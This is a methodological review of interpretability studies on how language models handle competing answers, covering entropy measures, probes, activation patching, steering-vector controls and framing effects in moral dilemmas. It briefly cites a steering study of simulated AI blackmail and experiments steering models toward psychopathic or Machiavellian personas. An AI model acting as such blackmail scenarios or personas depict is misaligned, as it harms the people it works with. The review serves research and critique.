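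The questions came from PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Harshavardhan sampled 20 answers to each question and computed the entropy of their first words, dividing it by log 20 so that it ranges from 0 to 1. Harshavardhan then compared 200 "ambiguous" questions, with entropy above 0.7, and 200 "unambiguous" ones, with entropy below 0.5. Ambiguous questions had significantly stronger negative correlations at two of the 13 layers tested, layers 0 and 12.

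These groups don't separate questions where the model is in conflict from questions where it isn't. If a model splits its probability evenly between two answers, the entropy is log 2 / log 20, or 0.23, which puts the question in the unambiguous group. An entropy of 0.7 is equivalent to about eight equally likely first words, so the ambiguous group probably contains many questions where the model was guessing. Counting first words also treats "USA" and "America" as different answers.

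The measure of rivalry has a similar problem, because a negative correlation across prompts means only that one feature tends to be strong when the other is weak. Features for France and Japan would show this pattern if each question were about one country or the other, even if the two features never competed within a question. The very small p-value at layer 0 (5.3 × 10⁻²⁶) isn't strong evidence either. The test compares correlations between up to 44,850 pairs of features, but these correlations all come from the same few hundred prompts and are far from independent.

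Harshavardhan's suggestion that the embeddings already encode uncertainty at layer 0, before any attention, can't be right. All measurements come from the last token, and before attention its vector contains nothing about the rest of the question.

To test causation, Harshavardhan took the 20 strongest pairs of rival features at layer 10 and steered along the difference between the two features in each pair, using 50 ambiguous questions per pair. At the lowest strength, the output changed in 20% of cases, compared with 14% for a random direction. The rival direction had the larger effect for 15 of the 20 pairs. But any direction that a model uses is likely to affect the output more than a random one, so a better control would be the difference between two features that aren't rivals. Harshavardhan also counted every change in the output, not just switches between competing answers, and steered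 at layer 10, where the difference in rivalry between the two groups was not significant.

A separate rivalry score for individual prompts predicted correct answers with an AUC of 0.689, compared with 0.808 for the top token's probability. A more direct way to test for competition would be to find prompts where both features are active, weaken one feature, and check whether the other feature and its answer become stronger.

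### Conflicting ethical readings and inconsistent choices

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, measure conflict with probes for two ethical theories. Deontology judges actions by rules and duties, and utilitarianism by their consequences for well-being. Xu and colleagues trained a linear probe for each on scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark with a separate set of scenarios for each theory. They then combined the two readings, taken 90% of the way through the network, into a conflict score:

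C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

Here p_d and p_u are the probabilities from the deontology and utilitarian probes, and c = 2|p − 0.5| is each probe's confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.64. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 give a score of zero, because the second probe's confidence is zero.

The researchers selected scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of conflict scores, sampled ten responses to each, and computed the entropy of the choices. Scenarios with higher conflict scores had higher entropy in all three models tested, with correlations of 0.36 in Mistral 7B, 0.29 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.32 in Llama 3.3 70B. Conflict scores therefore account for 8% to 13% of the variation in entropy in this sample. The correlations would probably be smaller across all scenarios, because leaving out the middle half tends to inflate them.

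Xu and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could explain the whole relationship. A confusing scenario may make the probes disagree and the choices vary, even if no ethical principles conflict. They propose controlling for several quantities, including the logit margin between the options. But if the model answers with a single letter, the margin almost completely determines the entropy of its sampled choices, so controlling for it would also remove any effect of real conflict. An independent measure of difficulty, such as how often people misread the scenario, would be a safer control.

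The probes may not measure ethical theories. When the researchers paraphrased the scenarios, the readings often changed, which suggests that the probes partly depend on wording. The probes also stayed confident on scenarios from another theory's set, even when they were often wrong. Each scenario belongs to only one set, so when two theories' probes are compared on it, at least one is working outside its training data, and a confident disagreement may just be an error by that probe.

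Steering along the probes' directions changed whether the model preferred option A or option B, but did not improve its ethical accuracy. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes capture the structure of the task rather than its ethical content. Some of the measured "conflict" may therefore be about the option labels. These results, which came from checks carried out after submission, leave the correlation without a clear interpretation.

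### What "resolved" can mean

Idioms are a cleaner case of competing interpretations, because both meanings are legitimate and each leads to different words. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 1B on unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". The next word could be "old" or "sick", which fit the figurative meaning, or "angry" or "mad", which fit the literal one. For each of 245 idioms, the researchers used a larger model to choose 20 tokens for each meaning, then added up the probabilities of each set.

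The model retrieves the figurative meaning early. When the researchers replaced the layer 1 attention output at the idiom with its average, the figurative probability fell by 0.30 and the literal probability rose by 0.16. Doing the same after layer 4 made almost no difference.

The literal meaning nevertheless continued to influence the output. Oh and colleagues used activation patching with paraphrases such as "He would die" and "He would kick the container" to separate two routes through the model. One goes through the word "because", which follows the idiom, and the other goes directly from the idiom to the final prediction. These are the largest average changes in probability at any layer:

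| Patch | Figurative tokens | Literal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Figurative paraphrase at "because" | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| Literal paraphrase at "because" | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| Figurative paraphrase in the direct route | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Literal paraphrase in the direct route | −0.10 | +0.10 |

Removing the literal meaning from the direct route had the largest effect, so that route mainly carries the literal meaning. The route through "because" mainly carries the figurative one.

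From layer 4, the vector at "because" resembles the figurative paraphrase more than the literal one, but the literal meaning can still reach the output by the other route. The vector at "because" is therefore not enough to show that the model has settled on the figurative meaning. "Resolved" could mean that one meaning is stronger at a particular position, that it is stronger in the output, or that the other meaning no longer affects the output. Only an intervention can establish the third.

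Context makes the meanings easier to separate, but it doesn't prevent the model from retrieving both. When an earlier sentence favoured the literal meaning, ablating an early MLP still lowered the figurative probability by up to 0.33, so the model had retrieved the figurative meaning anyway. Patching indicated that attention then used the context mainly in layers 2 to 6. With the logit lens, the effect of context became visible only from around layer 8 in the attention outputs and layer 10 in the MLP outputs, so a study that relied on the lens would have placed the resolution several layers too late.

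The idiom experiment also shows why next-token entropy can be high even when the model has fully settled on one meaning. If the model split all its probability equally among the 20 figurative tokens, next-token entropy would be 4.3 bits, even though the literal meaning received no probability. Entropy computed over the two sets, figurative and literal, would be zero. Conflict can also remain when entropy is low, as when Assefa and Cho's model gave confident answers while still representing a conflict between its documents.

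### Rival explanations of high entropy

Suppose that one document describes a person as a doctor, another describes the same person as a lawyer, and the model's next-token entropy is high when asked for the person's occupation. Conflict is the obvious explanation, but at least four others are possible:

| Explanation | What the distribution might contain | Test | Result that points to conflict instead |
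|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | "doctor" and "physician" | Add up the probabilities of all wordings of each occupation | Probability is still split between doctor and lawyer |
| Uncertain format | "doctor", "The" and a line break | Supply the opening words, so that the occupation has to come next | Entropy stays high, with both occupations as leading candidates |
| Missing knowledge | Dozens of occupations | Remove each document in turn | Each document alone produces a confident but different answer |
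| Learned hedging | "doctor" first, with a flatter distribution than usual | Make both documents say "doctor" | Entropy falls sharply |

The test for synonyms requires semantic entropy for longer answers. The format test changes the prompt, so it should also be run on documents that agree, to check that the new opening doesn't itself favour one occupation.

The test for missing knowledge works because a conflict needs two sources, each strong enough to produce an answer. If the output remains uncertain with only one document, the model may have failed to extract an answer from it or may give it little weight. For a conflict between a document and memory, the equivalent test is to ask the question without the document, and then to ask about an invented person with a document describing them, so that memory can't supply an answer.

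Learned hedging is the hardest explanation to separate from conflict. Capping the entropy neurons isn't enough, because it would also sharpen a distribution that was really split between two answers. In the version with two agreeing documents, the model can still copy but the documents don't conflict, so any remaining entropy can't come from a conflict between them. If entropy is higher when the documents disagree, we can compare the second occupation's logit with those of unrelated tokens to see whether it gained on everything else or the whole distribution flattened.

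Hedging may also come from post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. It concluded that these neurons can't explain why the two kinds of model differ in confidence. But the neurons could still contribute to the difference, because earlier layers could activate them more or less strongly after post-training. Comparing the neurons' activations on identical prompts in both versions would test this.

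## Steering experiments: telling a changed decision from a changed distribution

Steering tests whether an internal direction affects a model's choice, but adding a vector to the residual stream changes the whole next-token distribution. The model may switch to the other answer, become more confident in the one it already preferred, or start writing nonsense. The outcome depends partly on how large the added vector is.

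### Building a steering vector

The usual method, difference of means, starts with two sets of texts that differ in the behaviour of interest, such as cheerful and gloomy replies. Researchers run the model on both sets, average the residual stream at one layer over each set, and subtract one average from the other:

v = average(h, cheerful texts) − average(h, gloomy texts)

Adding αv at the same layer should then make a new reply more cheerful if α is positive and gloomier if it is negative.

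The vector contains every average difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, built vectors for 12 concepts, such as joy, evil and mathematics. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts that showed it. The contrasting set was either 500 texts showing the opposite or 500 texts that the model under study wrote from an empty prompt. With the empty-prompt texts, the vector may also capture the difference between following an instruction and writing freely, or between the styles of two models.

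Steering strengths are hard to compare between experiments because the vectors differ in length. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use strengths up to 200, while other researchers rescale their vectors and stop at 1.2.

As the steering strength grows, researchers can track the probabilities of particular tokens or the share of sampled replies that show the behaviour. The share of sampled replies can miss gradual changes. If the probability of a cheerful opening rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, a few dozen samples will probably contain no cheerful reply at either strength.

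### Why a token's probability can rise and then fall

Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that as steering gets stronger, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, so a stronger push towards "yes" can make "Yes" less likely. They prove this for a simplified model that multiplies one vector per prompt by an unembedding, with no layers in between and no final normalisation. They assume that the model has learned the next-token probabilities in its training data perfectly, and that each concept has its own separate set of tokens.

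In this model, steering changes the logits from Uh to Uh + αUv, so each token's logit moves at a constant rate. We can ignore any part of that rate that all tokens share, because it doesn't affect the probabilities. What remains is

M(z) = average log p(z) after the positive prompts − average log p(z) after the negative prompts

The steered probability is then proportional to the original probability times an exponential:

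p_α(z) ∝ p₀(z) · exp(αM(z))

The logarithm of this probability changes at the rate

M(z) − Σ p_α(w)M(w)

where the sum is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability while its own M is above that average. But steering moves probability towards tokens with high M, so the average keeps rising, and once it passes M(z), the token starts to lose probability. Only the tokens with the highest M rise throughout, and only those with the lowest M fall throughout.

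An invented example shows how this could mislead an experimenter. Suppose a model can answer "No" (M = 0), "Yes" (M = 2) or "Absolutely" (M = 3):

| Strength α | No | Yes | Absolutely | Both affirmative answers | Next-token entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
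| 4 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

The affirmative answer becomes more likely at every step, and the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" rises by exactly 2 each time. The probability of "Yes" itself falls after α = 2 because probability moves to a stronger affirmative answer, so someone who recorded only "Yes" might conclude that the steering had begun to backfire. Entropy is nearly the same in the first and last rows, although the answer has reversed.

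For a whole concept, the theory predicts a simpler curve. The total probability of the target concept's tokens always rises with α, roughly in an S-shape. An unrelated concept whose tokens have neither the highest nor the lowest M eventually disappears. (The paper's text describes such a concept as returning to its unsteered probability, but its formula sends the probability to zero.)

### What happens at large strengths

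Real transformers normalise the residual stream, which changes the outcome at large strengths. Once αv is much longer than everything else in the stream, normalisation leaves little besides the direction of v. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if the researcher steers every position in the prompt, the logits approach

U · norm(v)

The prompt no longer appears in this expression, so a strongly steered model gives the same next-token distribution whatever the question. It may still favour one of the competing answers, perhaps with low entropy, but it isn't answering the question. A simple check is to include some questions where the desired behaviour calls for "yes" and others where it calls for "no".

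Steering also has a cost at small strengths. In the simplified model, the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, increases by about

½ α² · (average variance of M)

so doubling a small push roughly quadruples the damage. The proof that any steering does damage relies on the assumption of perfect training, since no change can improve a perfect predictor. A real model could in principle gain from a small push. But when Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text, it rose on both sides of α = 0 in all the models they tested, then levelled off at large strengths.

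Their experiments on 11 models also showed the predicted rise and fall of individual tokens. They chose the tokens to plot from those that were most probable at a strength of 200, so these curves don't show how a typical token behaves. The prediction that the tokens with the highest M eventually win generally held only for steering at the last layer. The share of replies that another language model judged to show a concept mostly followed an S-curve. In some cases it dropped at intermediate strengths because punctuation became the most probable next token and the replies became incoherent. An experimenter who saw only the judge's verdicts could mistake this drop for a return to the original behaviour.

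### Steering as a shift in prior odds

With only two answers, the formula for steered probabilities reduces to a change of α(M(A) − M(B)) in the logit difference between A and B, which is linear in α. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar result from Bayes' rule and extends it to prompts that contain examples of the desired behaviour.

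Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by the strength of the evidence for it, so their logarithms add. Here the hypothesis is that the model should act like a certain persona, such as a narcissist. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a linear readout of the residual stream gives the log-odds of the persona. Adding αv then changes the log-odds by the same amount on every prompt, so they treat steering as a change to the prior.

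Examples in the prompt supply the evidence. For an ideal learner, N consistent examples would count N times as much as one. In language models each further example adds less than the one before, so Bigelow and colleagues use N raised to a power k below 1. The full model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + aα + γNᵏ

where p is the probability of the persona's answer and b is the log-odds with no steering or examples. (One equation in the paper has the sign of the log-odds reversed.) The persona's answer becomes the more likely one when the right-hand side passes zero, which happens at

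N* = (−(b + aα) / γ)^(1/k)

Suppose b = −6, γ = 1.5 and k = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples to reach even odds. Steering that adds 3 to the log-odds reduces this to 4.

The same equation explains how behaviour can change abruptly as steering increases without a sudden event inside the model. With 16 examples in the prompt, moving the steering term aα from −2 to +2 raises p from 0.12 to 0.88. With no examples, the same move raises p from 0.0003 to 0.018, which nobody reading the replies would notice. The log-odds increase by 4 in both cases.

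### How well the model fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. For each persona, they used 1,000 questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The prompts contained 0 to 128 earlier questions with the persona's answers, and they added the steering vector at layer 12.

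The persona's answer was "Yes" to half of the questions and "No" to the other half. A vector that only made "Yes" more likely would improve the match on one half and worsen it on the other, so it could not raise the average match close to 1.

They fitted the four constants separately for each persona, using the average answer probabilities at 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of examples. To test the fit, they withheld neighbouring strengths, usually three at a time, and predicted the results for them:

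| Model | Correlation, answer probabilities | Correlation, crossover point N* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

These numbers are impressive for a model with four constants. The test is fairly easy, though, because most of the withheld strengths lie between strengths used in the fit. Much of the grid is also easy to predict, since the probability stays near 1 once the prompt contains enough examples. Predicting the crossover point is harder and more informative.

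A good fit doesn't show that the language model carries out Bayesian inference. The equation is an ordinary logistic curve with one term for steering and one for examples, and any mechanism that adds the two effects would fit it equally well. The labels "prior" and "evidence" are an interpretation, because the sum is the same whether steering counts as part of the prior or the evidence.

The fit also holds only within a limited range. In Llama, it covers strengths from −3 to 3 for the first three personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. With much stronger steering, the average probability of the persona's answer goes to 0.5, even with many examples in the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues describe this as chance, but a model that always said "Yes" would also score 0.5, because "Yes" matches the persona half the time. The score therefore doesn't show whether the model gives both answers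 similar probability on each question or gives the same answer to every question. Giving the same answer to every question would fit the result of Taimeskhanov and colleagues at large strengths.

The model describes averages over many prompts better than individual prompts. It covers only two alternatives, so it can't represent a third answer such as "Absolutely" taking over from "Yes". Steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini-instruct, another language model tested.

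### A logit margin for moral stances

Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, use the logit difference to measure how steering affects moral judgements in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A typical prompt is "Lying to save lives is morally", and the competing answers are two groups of words:

margin = logit(acceptable, justified, …) − logit(wrong, unacceptable, …)

The effect of steering is the change in this margin. Each prompt has a slightly edited version that implies a different judgement, such as "Lying to save face is morally". Liga and Yu take the difference between the two prompts' MLP outputs at the last token, scale it, and add it in ten layers.

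Any intervention will move the margin a little, so the study sets a threshold using neutral prompts such as "The capital of France is". On these prompts, 95% of the changes in the margin were no larger than 0.078. A moral prompt counts as a success only if its margin changes by more than 0.078 in the expected direction.

At a strength of 1.2, the best of the six tested, 57 of 284 prompts (20.1%) passed. But a change of 0.078 would move an evenly balanced choice only from 50% to 52%.

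Another problem is that the threshold was set using neutral prompts steered at strengths of up to 1.0, while 47 of the moral prompts passed only at 1.2. At 1.0, only 10 moral prompts passed. If changes in the margin grow in proportion to the strength, the changes for those 47 prompts at 1.2 would be between 0.078 and 0.094, and a threshold set on neutral prompts at 1.2 would be at least 0.094. All 47 would then fail, and the success rate would return to about 3.5%. The assumption may not hold exactly, but running the neutral prompts at 1.2 would show whether the 47 still pass.

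In a second experiment, Liga and Yu changed only the neurons that differed most between the paired prompts, in two late layers. They report that with five or ten neurons per layer, a positive push flipped the stance on all 284 prompts and a negative push reversed it.

The result is less striking given how Liga and Yu chose the direction. They first gave each neuron a small test push and flipped its sign if the margin moved the wrong way. For small pushes, this nearly guarantees that a positive strength raises the margin and a negative one lowers it, even if the neurons have nothing to do with morality. A fair comparison would choose signs the same way for random neurons. Liga and Yu list random directions among their next steps. They also acknowledge that they chose the best strength on the same prompts they used to report the results.

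To check for side effects, the researchers compared the model's responses to neutral prompts with and without steering, and the text was identical in all 852 cases. The model always chose the most probable token in this test, so the text could change only if a different token became the most probable. Steering did change the margins on neutral prompts, as the threshold shows. A fair comparison would use the same measure for neutral and moral prompts.

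### When steering strengthens the original answer

Llama already preferred the permissive words on 253 of Liga and Yu's 284 prompts, so pushing it towards permissiveness could change its preferred answer on only 31. The "flips" on all 284 prompts must therefore include many cases where the model became slightly more permissive without changing its answer.

In the main experiment, too, at least 20 of the 57 successes left the original answer in the lead. Only 6 prompts moved in the restrictive direction, so at most 37 answers can have changed.

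Steering can shift the average logit difference and entropy substantially while changing few answers, which is a common way for it to look more successful than it is. For example, a model might answer 90 of 100 prompts with A and 10 with B. Steering towards A could raise the average logit difference by 1.5 and lower entropy, but change only three answers from B to A. Researchers should report how many of the prompts originally answered with B changed to A, which is 3 out of 10 here.

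Steering meant to promote B can also strengthen the original answer, A, and entropy alone would not reveal this failure. It happens when the vector raises the logit of A more than that of B. For example, if the texts in the positive set are more formal as well as more favourable to B, and A is the more formal word, the vector may favour A on some prompts.

### Irrelevant and random vectors

Even when steering changes the answer, the concept in the vector may not be responsible. *A Mechanistic Audit of LLM Policy Decision-Making under Concept Injection* (2026) tests this with invented policy scenarios, injecting some vectors that represent ethical considerations relevant to policymaking and others that represent unrelated themes. The irrelevant vectors changed the model's decisions at least as often as the relevant ones. How the scenario framed the policy also mattered more than whether the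 injected concept was relevant.

The log-odds model suggests a reason. A small push in almost any direction can change the answer when the framing leaves the model close to even odds, but neither kind of vector may be enough when the framing strongly favours one option. A high flip rate can therefore show that the decision was easy to change without showing that the model used the concept to make it.

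Flip rates also don't show the direction of the change. Suppose two vectors each have a flip rate of 30%. One always moves the model towards the option that its concept supports, and the other moves it towards each option equally often. Only the first has a predictable effect on the decision. Assefa and Cho avoided this problem by counting how many switches went in the intended direction.

The most basic control is a random vector of the same length. This control overturned the result of the belief-action experiment. In a study of simulated blackmail, a random vector of equal length had the same effect as an early version of the chosen vector. Without the comparison, either effect could have been mistaken for evidence that the researchers had found the relevant direction.

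One random vector isn't enough as a control, because some random directions have much larger effects than others. Researchers should draw many and report where the chosen vector's effect falls among theirs. They should also treat the random vectors exactly like the chosen one. If they try ten layers and six strengths for the chosen vector and report the best result, they should search the same 60 combinations for each random vector.

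Beating random vectors of equal length, as with Harshavardhan's rival features, is still a fairly weak test. The irrelevant themes in the policy audit are a better control because they are also real concepts.

### Matching the change in entropy

Another control matches entropy instead of the length of the steering vector. If steering lowers next-token entropy, the researcher can lower the temperature of the unsteered model until its entropy falls by the same amount. In the earlier worked example, steering might change the probabilities from 0.70 and 0.30 to 0.05 and 0.95, while the matching temperature gives 0.95 and 0.05. The two distributions have equal entropy but favor opposite answers, so sharpening can't explain the difference between them.

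Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) include such a control in their work on Neural FOXP2, a method for making Llama 3 8B answer in Hindi or Spanish by default. The method finds features that are more active for the chosen language, then strengthens them and weakens a tendency towards English. The main measure for Hindi combines the probability of Hindi tokens with the result from a program that identifies languages. The control, an intervention that changes entropy by the same amount as the full method (−0.19), scores 0.32, while the full method scores 0.78. Editing the same number of random features gives 0.15, and the unedited model scores 0.10.

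These numbers can't count as firm measurements. Saha and colleagues describe the figures in an appendix table, which adds confidence intervals to the main results, as "illustrative placeholders". They also report a score of 0.10 for the unedited model, which is hard to reconcile with their definition of the score as the share of prompts on which two changes from the unedited model both reach fixed thresholds. The unedited model shows no change from itself on any prompt, so its score should be exactly 0, or exactly 1 if the thresholds are zero or lower. The design is worth copying, but the results don't establish how well the method works.

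The temperature control can't reorder the tokens, so any vector that changes the top token, even a random one, will outperform it. Saha and colleagues also propose adding random noise with a matched effect on entropy. This is a more demanding comparison because the noise can reorder the tokens. It's better to match the entropy separately for each prompt, because an average change of −0.19 could combine large increases on some prompts with large decreases on others.

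### Entropy as a measure of fluency

Some papers on editing or steering models report an entropy computed from generated text rather than from the next-token distribution. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses one to measure fluency. It counts the pairs and triples of consecutive words in the generated text and computes the entropy of their frequencies. Repetitive text scores lower than varied text.

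Low values of the two measures therefore mean very different things. When Zeng's steered model wrote "like" 339 times, nearly every pair of adjacent words was the same, so the fluency measure would be close to zero. Next-token entropy would probably also be low there, because the next word is easy to predict. A reader could mistake either low value for a sign of a firm decision when the model had in fact broken down. Before comparing entropies between papers, readers should check whether each was calculated from probabilities at one position or from word counts in a finished text.

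### Answers formed over many tokens

The measures so far assume that the answer appears at a known position. When a model reasons for 200 tokens before it answers, the choice may depend on an earlier word that isn't one of the competing answers. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) introduced forking-paths analysis, which estimates how the likely final answer changes as the text develops.

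The method starts with one complete response. At each position, it takes the tokens that the model could plausibly have written there and lets the model continue many times from each one. The researchers record the final answer of every continuation. They then weight the results by the probability of each alternative token:

P(final answer A) = Σ p(w) · (share of continuations after w that end in A)

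where w runs over the alternative tokens. Repeating this at every position gives a curve for each answer, and a sharp change in the curves marks a fork. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues found many forks, sometimes at tokens as unremarkable as punctuation marks.

An invented example shows the difference from next-token entropy. At one position, the model writes "So" or "Thus" with probability 0.5 each, and 90% of the continuations end in A after either word. At another, it writes "So" with probability 0.8 and "However" with probability 0.2. After "So", 90% of the continuations end in A, but after "However" only 10% do.

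| Next word | Next-token entropy (bits) | Probability of final answer A | Entropy over final answers (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So" or "Thus" | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| "So" or "However" | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The choice of word affects the answer at the second position but not at the first, even though the first has higher next-token entropy. Entropy over final answers is decision entropy applied to the end of the response, with different wordings of the same answer counted as one.

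The drawback is the amount of computation. With three alternatives at each of 200 positions and 30 continuations from each alternative, analyzing a single response requires generating 18,000 continuations. The estimates are also noisy, since a share of 50% based on 30 continuations has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

Zur, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Aware of the Road Not Taken?*, combined this method with steering. They found that a model is easier to steer at tokens where its final answer is still uncertain, and suggest that steering works best before the model has committed to an answer. They also found that the model's internal activations could predict the distribution of final answers, so the activations contain information about that distribution before the model finishes its reasoning.

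The link between uncertainty and steering helps predict where an intervention is likely to work, but it is weaker evidence that the model passes through a moment of commitment. In the log-odds model, a constant shift in log-odds changes the probability most near even odds. Lowering the log-odds of A by 1 reduces its probability from 0.50 to 0.27 if the model is undecided, but only from 0.98 to 0.95 if it strongly favours A. Steering would therefore seem to become less effective as the model became more certain, even if it moved the log-odds by the same amount at every token.

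To test for commitment, researchers could convert the estimated probabilities to log-odds and compare the effect of the same push at different tokens. If the effect on the log-odds stays constant, the model's growing certainty alone explains why later steering changes fewer answers. If the effect shrinks after a particular token, the model has become less sensitive to the push. The test would require many more continuations at the later tokens, because 30 continuations could easily all end in A whether the probability of A is 0.95 or 0.999.

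## Moral dilemmas in different wordings: how the prompt changes the measurement

Moral dilemmas rarely have an agreed answer, so researchers can't check a model's choice against a correct one. But they can reword a dilemma and see whether the choice changes. A change may mean that the model responds to a morally relevant detail. It may also come from the order of the options, the form of the question or the position where the researchers measure.

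### One hundred dilemmas in three framings

*Decoded but Unused* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares two versions of Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model: the pretrained version and one further trained to follow requests (instruction tuning). The study uses 50 dilemmas from each of two fantasy series, *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. It presents each dilemma in three framings: sympathetic to the person who acts, condemning, and abstract.

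The score for each prompt is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" at the last token. The framing shift is the score for the sympathetic version minus the score for the condemning one.

| Measurement | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Average framing shift (logits) | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| Dilemmas with a positive shift | 51 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
| Best accuracy of a probe for the framing | 0.92 | 0.97 |
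| Peak alignment of the framing with "Yes" minus "No" | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The probes distinguish sympathetic from condemning versions. The last row compares two directions in the residual stream. One is the difference between the average vectors for the two framings, and the other is the difference between the unembedding rows for "Yes" and "No". A value of 0 means the directions are at right angles, and 1 means they coincide.

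Both models contain information about the framing, but only the tuned model's scores depend on it. Konrad and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changes how the model uses this information rather than creating it.

The probes may partly detect style, since their accuracy was at least 85% at every layer, including the first. In *Shingeki no Features*, an earlier version of the study with 40 dilemmas, the best accuracy was 80% after controlling for writing style.

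The pretrained model's framing shifts were tiny on almost every dilemma, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 logits, judging by the reported confidence interval. A simpler explanation for this is that a model trained only to continue text may not treat the end of the prompt as a place for "Yes" or "No". Asking it questions with obvious answers in the same format would test this. If the score hardly moves there either, the model isn't answering, and the experiment can't show whether framing would affect its judgement.

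### What the logit lens missed

In the tuned model, the logit lens gives almost the same score for all three framings through the first 20 layers, after which the scores separate. Activation patching reveals the effect earlier. Konrad and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last token, just before layer 20, between runs on the condemning and sympathetic versions. On the 83 dilemmas where the two scores differed by at least 2, a vector from the condemning version closed 89% of the gap, and one from the sympathetic version closed 52%. On the 65 dilemmas where the scores differed by at least 4, the figures were 79% and 23%.

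They suggest that condemning vectors work better because the model leans towards "No" anyway. Its average score on the abstract versions was −8.

Most of the information in the patch lies outside the direction that the lens reads. Removing the Yes–No direction at layer 20 reduced the framing shift by only 20%. Removing four directions that capture the framing, after taking out any overlap with the Yes–No direction, reduced it by 82%. The most effective of 20 random sets of four directions reduced it by 23%. As with the idioms, the logit lens therefore shows the effect several layers too late.

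Ten attention heads in layers 23 to 25 then contribute much of the final difference. Replacing their outputs with averages lowered the framing shift from 12.18 to 5.04, while replacing those of ten random heads barely changed it. The researchers chose the heads and the four directions using the same 100 dilemmas, so these effects could be smaller on new dilemmas.

The patching results cover only the tuned model. The method divides by the difference between the two original scores, and hardly any dilemma would reach the minimum difference of 2 in the pretrained model.

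### Wording and content

The average framing shift is 12.18 logits, which multiplies the odds of "Yes" over "No" by nearly 200,000, but a few dilemmas with very large shifts inflate this average. The median shift is 6.83 logits, which multiplies the odds by about 900. The steering experiments showed that even a large shift doesn't always change the verdict.

The versions also differ in more than wording. In one *Game of Thrones* dilemma, a servant dies holding a door shut so that others can escape. The sympathetic version praises his sacrifice, while the condemning version blames the family that used him, so the question "Are these actions justified?" refers to the servant's actions in one version and the family's in the other. In an *Attack on Titan* dilemma about a mass killing, the sympathetic version explains that other nations plan to exterminate the killer's people, and the condemning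 version leaves this out. A model that changes its verdict between versions could therefore be responding reasonably to different facts.

Names also affect the framing shift. Replacing them in 40 of the dilemmas lowered the average from 8.96 to 6.19. The model may recognise the stories by the original names, or the names may carry associations of their own.

In 15 dilemmas, the sympathetic version is a wrongdoer's own account. Excluding these raises the average shift to 15.22, which implies an average of about −5 for the 15. In those dilemmas, the model was on average harsher when the wrongdoer defended the act than when someone else condemned it. Konrad and colleagues interpret this result as resistance to the narrator's voice, but a model that ignored the narrator would have a shift near zero.

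All ten tuned models had positive average shifts, from 3.60 in Llama 3.1 8B to 17.75 in Qwen 2.5 32B. The study included a pretrained counterpart only for Gemma 3 4B, so the claim about instruction tuning is based on one pair. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) compares seven pairs of pretrained and tuned models on a different measure, the effects of attention heads on moral prompts. Tuning reduced the summed effects by 13% to 48% in four small models and changed them by −14% to +20% in three larger ones. The distribution of the effect across heads changed little. This is consistent with tuning reusing existing structure, but none of these pairs showed a jump like Gemma's, from almost no effect to a large one.

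### Reversing the emphasis and adding context

In a 2025 experiment, researchers asked Llama 70B to rate moral statements, and versions with the emphasis reversed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One statement said it was permissible to manipulate and humiliate someone to stop them from harming countless innocents. The reversed version said it was necessary to risk that harm rather than manipulate and humiliate the person. Agreeing with the second means disagreeing with the first, so the researchers flipped the scale before comparing the ratings.

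Llama's average ratings on the original statements were between 2 and 3, which suggested strong opposition to harming one person for a greater good. Its ratings on most of the reversed statements suggested acceptance of such harm. A general tendency to disagree would produce this pattern. If the model rates both versions of a statement 2, its score for accepting harm is 2 on the original and 6 on the reversed version, where the scale is flipped.

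The researchers also steered Llama 3.3 along 59 features related to morality, which moved its ratings more on the reversed statements than on the originals. This could mean that the wording affects how the model weighs the dilemma, or only that the model was closer to undecided on the reversed statements. Comparing log-odds would help distinguish these explanations.

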